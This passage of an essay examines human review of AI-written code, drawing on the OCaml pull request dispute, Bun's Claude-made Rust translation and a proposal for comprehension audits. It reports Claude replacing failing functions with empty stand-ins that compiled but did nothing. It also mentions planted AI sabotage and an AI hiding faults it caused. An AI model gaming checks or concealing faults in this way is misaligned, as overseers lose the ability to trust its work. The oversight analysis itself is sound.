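Varda's statement also hints that a programmer working with an agent risks deciding on a requirement and then assuming that the code enforces it. When she writes the code herself, she usually deals with a requirement by writing the check, so there is little gap between thinking of it and adding it. This is speculation from a single case, and programmers who work by hand forget things too.

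### The OCaml pull request

The maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected a change without fully reviewing it. The change was meant to improve OCaml's support for debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and look at its variables. For this to work, the compiler has to record which machine instructions belong to which line of source code and where the program keeps each variable. DWARF is a standard format for these records. Joel Reymont, an OCaml user who couldn't debug compiled programs on his Mac, submitted a pull request in late 2025 that added DWARF records.

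In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont says that he wrote none of the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of it over several days while ChatGPT 5 reviewed it, and ChatGPT wrote roughly the last 10% after Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont directed the models, reviewed their work and stopped them from taking shortcuts. He writes that he would not have known how to build the feature himself, but that he could follow the implementation and reason about it. He asked people to bring any problems to him.

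Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, a second-hand summary, lists his reasons. They concern review capacity, copyright and design, and each would need a quite different answer.

OCaml has long been short of reviewers, and Scherer warned that large changes made with little effort could overwhelm them. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment read 85 lines an hour. At that rate, reading 13,000 lines would take about 153 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Tests and documentation may be faster to read, but compiler code is probably slower to read than the small programs in the experiment.

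If a stranger had written the same 13,000 lines by hand, reviewers would have had just as much to read. But writing them might have taken months, and few people spend that long without first finding out whether the project wants the result. An agent can produce such a change in days, so projects may receive many more of them. Reymont at least disclosed how he had worked. In another forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a software maintainer complains of contributors who hide their use of AI. The maintainer also once had to restart a review because the contributor had reworked the pull request partway through.

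**Copyright.** The new files named Mark Shinwell of Jane Street, a trading firm, as an author. Shinwell contributes to OxCaml, an extended version of OCaml that already has DWARF support, and another OCaml contributor noted that many of the files appeared to copy OxCaml's work. When people asked about the attribution, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted on joshua stein's website, 2025).

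Reymont had an AI compare the code with OxCaml's, and it reported substantial differences. 21CTO attributes this check to Shinwell, but Reymont writes that he ran it himself. The check doesn't settle whether the code derives from OxCaml's, because code can differ in many places and still derive from someone else's work. Looking for defects wouldn't settle it either, because a change can work perfectly and still expose a project to a legal dispute.

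Nobody had agreed on a design with the maintainers beforehand. Scherer was also concerned about long-term maintenance and about parallel work in OxCaml that wasn't yet ready to merge. Reymont quotes a maintainer who wrote that the difficulty had always been to find an approach with a "reasonable maintenance burden". Naur's group A made a similar judgement about group B's patches, but at the proposal stage. A short discussion in advance might have led Reymont to make a smaller change or help with OxCaml's version.

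Reymont replied that he was a user whose needs nobody had met for years. He said the code seemed clean, all the tests passed, and the documentation was in order. He also argued that long discussions in advance don't suit how he works, because he gets the most from an agent by giving it a goal and reviewing what it does. He wrote that other projects had reacted in much the same way. A maintainer partly agreed, describing the dispute as a clash between incompatible ways of developing software, neither fundamentally wrong, and conceding that OCaml had no clear policy on AI-assisted contributions.

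The passing tests are relevant to whether the feature works, but not to who will repair it in three years. Reymont's offer to handle problems himself is a better answer to that. The maintainers still had to judge how much the offer was worth, and he had already let one odd thing through without asking why. (It was a name at the top of a file, though, and he may have understood the code itself much better.)

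None of the reasons 21CTO lists is a defect in the code, so the refusal doesn't show that the code was bad. It also doesn't show that the maintainers couldn't have understood it. They had limited time and chose not to spend it on a change they hadn't asked for. As a result, other users went without the feature for longer, though Reymont could keep using his own version.

### Bun's translation into Rust

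Jarred Sumner had to judge a much larger change, but to his own program, Bun. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for installing, combining and testing JavaScript code. He wrote the first version by hand in about a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects code with many such mistakes.

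In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. He has an interest in the project looking successful, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

He wanted a translation that kept Bun's architecture and behaviour. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewing copies were told to assume that the code was wrong, and were not given the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.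 In one case, a reviewing copy found that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released a piece of memory while another library was still using it.

### Checking the new program against the old one

The main check on the translation was Bun's existing test suite. The suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without being rewritten. On Linux, it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked for himself that the tests were running.

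He had good reason to check, because when he had earlier asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Tests can expose such stand-ins, but only if the agents don't weaken the tests.

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Nobody can try every input to a program as large as Bun, so a test suite covers a limited number of cases that somebody chose. A team can test more cases by running the old and new programs on the same fresh inputs. The old program's output serves as the expected answer, so nobody has to write one.

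The shop could use this method if it replaced its export program. Suppose it runs both programs on the same 3,000 orders, drawn at random from last year's. If every result matches, the shop can be 95% confident that the programs differ on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such orders. (If they differed on exactly 1 in 1,000, all 3,000 results would match only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) A new program that put the commas back into addresses would fail this comparison almost immediately, even if everyone at the shop had forgotten about the warehouse.

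Bun's 1.39 million checks can't be used for a calculation like this, because they are not a random sample of what users do. The comparison is also much less useful when people want the program to behave differently. The office had originally asked for a change in how addresses came out, so the old and new files were supposed to differ. To decide which differences were right, someone would have needed to know about the warehouse.

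### What Sumner read, and what broke

The translation added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, more than one per second, so nobody could have read all of it. Sumner read the translation guide and a file of decisions about memory, and watched the workflows' output. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching places where the Rust code departed from the Zig, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, though he gives no figure.

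When he saw the same problem repeatedly, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each case. For example, when Claude began writing long comments to justify workarounds, he told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He focused much of his attention on the process, which makes sense if one instruction affects thousands of lines.

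By early July, about eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version didn't have. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently, as in this simplified example:

```
assert(addFile(file));          // Zig: adds the file
debug_assert!(add_file(file));  // Rust: does nothing in the released version
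```

Both lines contain an assertion, a check that programmers use to catch their own mistakes. Zig runs the code inside the brackets in every version of the program, but Rust removes the whole line from the version that users receive. The debug version of Bun therefore worked, while the released version never added the file, and in some cases web pages stopped updating properly while developers were working on them. The two lines looked so alike that a person comparing them might well have approved them, so more reading would not necessarily have caught this fault.

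Another fault was easier to see. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the translated code set the size of its overflow blocks to 64, where the original used a much larger number. A comment beside the 64 marked it as a temporary stand-in, and a careful reader who reached the comment could have asked about it. The smaller block size cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects ran into the limit. The lower limit also exposed an old error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

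The new version of Bun also crashed on some text files with an odd byte at the end, which the Zig version had silently ignored. Goedecke opposes rewriting large systems from scratch because of unusual cases like this, but a translation that starts from the old code can preserve most of them without anyone listing them. Bun seems to be an exception to his rule that successful rewrites go piece by piece.

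Sumner also counts 128 old bugs that the Rust version fixes. When he had Bun package the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory by the end and the new one used 609 MB. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

That is considerable real use, but Claude Code may not use every part of Bun. As of 19 July, other users could get the Rust version only as a preview, so some regressions may not have shown up yet.

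### Why Bun was a favourable case

Bun's old program already defined what the new one should do, whereas with a new feature someone has to work that out. The tests also existed before the agents started, so they didn't depend on the agents' assumptions. Rust's compiler also checked for memory mistakes, although about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker.

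The agents also had the old source code to work from, and nineteen regressions still got past more than a million checks. Bun's success therefore doesn't show that a team could throw away its code and have agents rebuild it from the tests alone, as some supporters of "regenerative software" hope.

People's understanding of the program probably survived as well. Sumner writes that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, and he prints two nearly identical versions of a function. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory because the design hadn't changed. This is Sumner's impression, and nobody has tested it. The team also plans to rewrite the code gradually in a more typical Rust style. As it does, knowledge of the Zig version will become less useful, and the team will have less reason to rely on the old program to answer questions about the new one.

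A faithful translation also keeps the original's weaknesses. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) recalls that when Sumner joined the Zig community about five years ago, he took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. Kelley created Zig, so he too has a stake in the comparison. He thought this was a healthy way to learn. But if Bun's design has weaknesses from that period, matching the old behaviour would not reveal them.

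Since the merge, Bun's team has added checks that don't depend on the old version. It runs a fuzzer, a program that creates huge numbers of unusual inputs, on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The fuzzer sends any bugs to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. After 100 billion runs, the process had produced about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read easily.

### Reading, refusal, or a test of behaviour

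Cloudflare relied on experts to read the code, but an independent test could have helped. OAuth is a public standard that many servers implement, so the engineers could have sent the same requests to an established server and to their own library and compared the results. Someone would still have had to think of including a request with an unregistered address.

A similar comparison would have helped the OCaml maintainers less. They could have checked Reymont's debugging records against OxCaml's, and good results would have made the feature look more trustworthy. But they would still have had to settle the copyright question and find someone to maintain the code. Refusing took much less of their time, and it left open whether the code was good.

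Sumner relied mainly on tests, but he also knew the program, read part of the translation and had a team that would maintain the result. Bun's team would have had good reason to refuse the same million lines from a stranger, even with the same passing tests.

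## A proposal to examine developers on the AI-written work they approve

Many of the faults in Bun's translation were easy to see once someone ran the program, and the team fixed them within weeks. A fault in the code that trains or tests an AI model can be much harder to notice and undo. Suppose an agent writes a program that scores new models for safety, and the program gives full marks to any model that crashes partway through the test. Nothing visibly breaks, so the company trusts a model it shouldn't and may then use that model to write more of its code.

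*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors orally examine AI developers on work the developers have approved. If the developers can't explain the work, their company would have to pause it. No company had tried this as of October 2026, when the proposal was made. The proposal is for companies building the most advanced models. If a flaw in their research code gets into a trained model, they may have to retrain the model, if they detect the flaw at all. They also use new models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at release come too late.

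### What people at AI companies say about reading the code

In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that once Claude's code was as good as its engineers' code, they would stop writing code and only review it. If they couldn't keep up with Claude, human review would "become the bottleneck to AI development". In the same article, Anthropic said review had already become a bottleneck. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

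A bottleneck is in some ways reassuring because it means code is waiting for people to read it, but a company may clear the queue by reading less. Some staff describe something like that. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

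These three people's impressions can't show how common the problem is, and the companies' published measures don't settle the matter either. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

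### How an audit would work

Ideally, external auditors would spend months inside a company, with access to its code, documents and plans. They would need to be as expert as the people they examine, and they would rotate so that a team doesn't always face the same auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, though neither promise covers testing what staff understand. A company could also use internal auditors. In either case, a separate board would supervise the auditors.

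The auditors examine people on a "contribution", a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new dataset, a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, and the people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all of it. Unlike a limit on the size of changes, this rule still works if an agent splits its work into smaller pieces.

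Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or unusual, or because of a warning sign, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers write fewer comments per line. The auditors study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who had a material role.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit assesses what they understood when they approved the work.

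Contributors need to deeply understand the design, how the code behaves, and how they made their decisions. They also need to be familiar with the main findings and how they analysed the results. They don't need to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what people in the field generally know. The audit covers only the parts that people designed or chose, which answers the objection that nobody fully understands such models.

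A team passes if at least one contributor can adequately answer questions about each important aspect, so no single person has to know everything. If the expert on an important system leaves, the people who continue the work get about two months to rebuild the missing knowledge.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with two invented cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In one, agents have written about 70% of a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them, and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the design well. When the auditor asks about training runs that stop early, he answers that the program leaves them out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in a stopped run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model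 could rank first. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the examination.

The colleagues who approved each pull request in this story had apparently also missed the problem. A request to point to the relevant lines exposed the gap. A questionnaire about design probably would not have, because the leader's answer about the design was correct.

### Grades and the pause

The auditors grade a contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers weaknesses in less important parts, or gaps that arose because somebody left, and the responsible manager gets a deadline to fix them. A contribution fails if the auditors find a single critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in a central part of the work.

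After a failure, the contributors stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The company can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

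The pause gives the audit consequences that a survey would lack, but it also gives everyone involved a strong reason to want the developers to pass. A failure on the code that trains a flagship model could hold up the whole company, while one on a minor tool might cause little delay. Auditors would therefore face the most pressure to pass developers on the code where an honest grade is most important.

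### How many audits are enough

A company can't examine every contribution, so the proposal relies on sampling. Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail if someone audited them. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, the chance that *n* contributions all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

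If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, so the chance of finding at least one failure is about 99%. The table shows how many audits it takes to reach a given chance of finding a failure at different failure rates.

| Share that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
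| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many contributions the company produces, as long as there are many more contributions than audits. That makes sampling attractive when output is growing quickly. But the method is designed to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, 17 audits still have a 17% chance of finding no failures, and the sample may not include the one contribution that does serious harm.

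The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that the results are independent. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors save time by doing all 17 audits in four randomly chosen teams, their chance of finding a failure drops from 99% to about 68% (1 − 0.75⁴), because every audit within a team gives the same result.

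It also assumes that the auditors grade accurately. If they recognise only half of the real failures, *p* is effectively 12.5%, and 17 audits have a 90% chance of producing at least one failing grade. Wrongly failing teams causes more trouble. If auditors fail 5% of teams that do understand their work, 17 audits at a company with no real problem have a 58% chance of producing at least one failing grade. One failing grade should therefore lead to a closer look, as Bodkin and colleagues intend, but it doesn't show that understanding is declining across the company.

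### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human attention is already falling by studying 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared pull requests from October 2025 to June 2026 with those from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. They counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a trace of a coding agent, such as a standard signature. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% did. Many tools leave no trace, so the real share must be higher, and some of the changes counted as "non-AI" are AI-written too.

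Bodkin and colleagues put accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter in a separate group called "fleet operators". They chose these accounts by volume alone and did not check how much each one used AI, though they see the accounts as automated and the name suggests people running fleets of agents. The table shows the figures for June 2026.

| | Non-AI | AI | Fleet operators |
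|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review, all changes counted equally | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Share with a human review, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Share with a human review, long-active repositories only | 82% | 75% | 44% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed changes | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Throughout the nine months, humans reviewed about 80% of non-AI changes, roughly the same share as in early 2024. They reviewed AI changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This comparison counts every pull request equally, so a repository with many AI changes has a large effect on the result. The gap disappears if repositories are weighted by their number of active core contributors. Most contributors therefore seem to work on projects where AI changes are reviewed about as often as other changes. The unreviewed AI changes are concentrated in projects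 with many AI changes per contributor, where there may be too few people to read them.

The review rate for fleet operators fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026. The rate was already low in early 2024, so agents can't be the whole explanation. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, it was about 40%, which suggests that much of the fall came from newer or less active projects. Still, fleet operators' share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%, so the changes least likely to be reviewed make up a growing part of the total.

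A review here means any formal review by another person, so it includes silent approvals. Only 20% to 26% of the changes outside the fleet group had a human comment on particular lines, which means that roughly two-thirds or more of the reviewed changes had none. (Some may have had a written summary, which the study didn't count as a comment.)

Bodkin and colleagues put more weight on the comments than on the review rate. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 level for non-AI changes and to 36% for AI changes. However, their monthly figures show that the average reviewed non-AI change also grew, from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per non-AI change fell only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10, and AI changes got just as many comments each. Reviewers are probably paying less attention to each line, but some of the added lines may be in generated files that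 nobody needs to read closely.

Open-source projects also differ from the private work of large AI companies, and a falling comment rate doesn't show that anyone understands less. The proposal uses such figures only to help auditors decide where to look.

### Cost, rehearsal and the lack of a trial

The main weakness of comprehension audits is that nobody has tried them. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the grading rules as immature. They suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits at a leading AI company, with no binding consequences. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit.

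Seven hours of staff time is not much for checking an important piece of work. The auditors' 45 hours are harder to find, because few people know enough to question the builders of an advanced model, and most of those who do could be building one themselves. The few existing audit organisations also may not be independent, since they mostly depend on companies choosing to let them in. To address these problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a handful of companies, and eventually having governments require the audits and bar companies from choosing their own auditors.

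In the pilot, two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and they should agree at least 90% of the time. Their agreement rate would show whether the rules are clear, but not whether they measure understanding, since both auditors could be fooled. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits missed the gaps. A company could test the audits by including people who had never worked on the contribution and had only an evening to study it with an AI's help. If the auditors couldn't tell them from the real contributors, a pass would be very weak evidence that someone understood their work.

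Such a check would also measure how well people can rehearse. Bodkin and colleagues expect short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers to make cramming difficult. To give people less reason to cheat, they also want companies to promise that audits won't harm anyone's career. That promise may not be enough, because a developer whose failure delays a release will feel pressure from colleagues even if her manager never mentions it. An honest developer may also do worse than someone who read the code last night, because she has forgotten details she knew when she approved it two months earlier.

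Rehearsal still serves part of the aim, because someone who studies the code to get through an audit understands it better afterwards. The prospect of an audit might also change how people work the rest of the time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In the memory experiments that Oertel and colleagues describe, relying on an aid did almost no harm when people knew a test was coming. But those people were certain to face a test, whereas a developer in a company that audits two contributions a week may reasonably expect never to be chosen.

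### Passing the examination and catching the fault

A developer who can explain her work may still miss a flaw in it. Cloudflare's library was missing an address check. Kenton Varda knew that requirement well and could probably have answered any general question about it. An auditor would have exposed the flaw by asking him to point to the line that performed the check, as in the invented case, but only if she had thought to ask about that requirement.

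In the second invented case, an engineer gets a strange result on one benchmark, reruns the test under different conditions, gets a normal result and reports only that one. Under questioning, she lists three possible causes of the strange result and explains why she didn't investigate further, but admits that she can't justify excluding the first run. She passes because the auditors treat this as poor scientific judgement, not a lack of understanding. This rule keeps the audits from becoming general quality inspections and gives people less reason to hide their mistakes, but it also means a company could pass every audit and still report unreliable results.

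In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue for a minimum level of human understanding and suggest tests that come closer to measuring what oversight requires. They call this minimum the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI that does it. A person above the threshold can check whether an output is right instead of merely plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Approval from someone below the threshold is only a formality.

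For software engineers, Lin and colleagues propose unaided checks such as finding the cause of a planted bug or explaining the reasons for an extension before writing it. The second check resembles Naur's test of whether a programmer can see how a program should change. Bodkin and colleagues' questions mostly cover Naur's other two tests, which are whether the programmer can explain the program and justify it. An auditor could easily combine the approaches by adding a fault to a copy of the contribution and asking the team to diagnose it. This would take longer than a conversation, but the result would depend less on opinion.

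Lin and colleagues don't say where the threshold lies for any job, and they present no data to show that oversight collapses suddenly instead of weakening gradually. Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with a consequence, though their pass mark is also a matter of judgement. They also apply it to the team, which may be too lenient. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a higher standard for collective understanding. Members must also be able to find and combine one another's expertise, examine disagreements, and keep this ability as people come and go. If one person in the shop knew the export program and another knew the warehouse, each could answer questions about their own part, but the labels would still come out wrong if the two never spoke about commas. An auditor could test for this by asking what else reads the file and seeing whether the two work it out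 together.

### Judging results instead of understanding

If the purpose of understanding is to prevent harm, a company could measure the harm directly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest such measures, among many others. They define oversight as understanding the development process and using that understanding to control it. They are concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

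One of their measures is to look back at known defects and record what kind of review each had passed, how serious the defect was, and how long it took to find. In another, a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual safeguards catch the sabotage. Both produce evidence about what oversight achieves that doesn't depend on how well someone speaks in a meeting.

Bodkin and colleagues object that counts of past defects come late and give a company no threshold for stopping. The first objection is serious in AI development, because a flaw in how a company tests its models may never appear in its list of defects. It applies less to staged sabotage, which a company can run before anything goes wrong. The second objection is weaker, because a company could commit to pausing if its reviewers miss more than a certain share of planted faults. That limit would be no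 more arbitrary than an auditor's standard for adequate understanding.

Some people go further and expect AI to take over the checking as well. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. In another case, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. Lin and colleagues reply, much as Bainbridge did, that people lose abilities they rarely use, and add that people will still have to step in when something unusual happens. That second claim assumes that people would handle unusual cases better than the AI, and Claude's diagnosis is a small piece of evidence against that assumption.

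A better reason to keep people who understand the work is that an AI can be good at finding faults and still not report one it caused, or have goals other than the ones people want. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. That puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable when the system under review may help build the next one. But no one has made a strong case that human review is safe either, and developers passing an audit wouldn't be enough to make one.

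A company could also use the two approaches to test each other. It could audit a random sample of contributions, keep the grades from influencing how it later looks for defects, and count the serious faults found in each contribution over the following year. It would have to leave the pause out of this trial, as the pilot does, because teams that failed would otherwise repair their work. If contributions with poor grades had more faults, or faults that took longer to fix, companies would have a good reason to pay for the audits. If not, they would do better to spend the auditors' time on planting faults and seeing who finds them.
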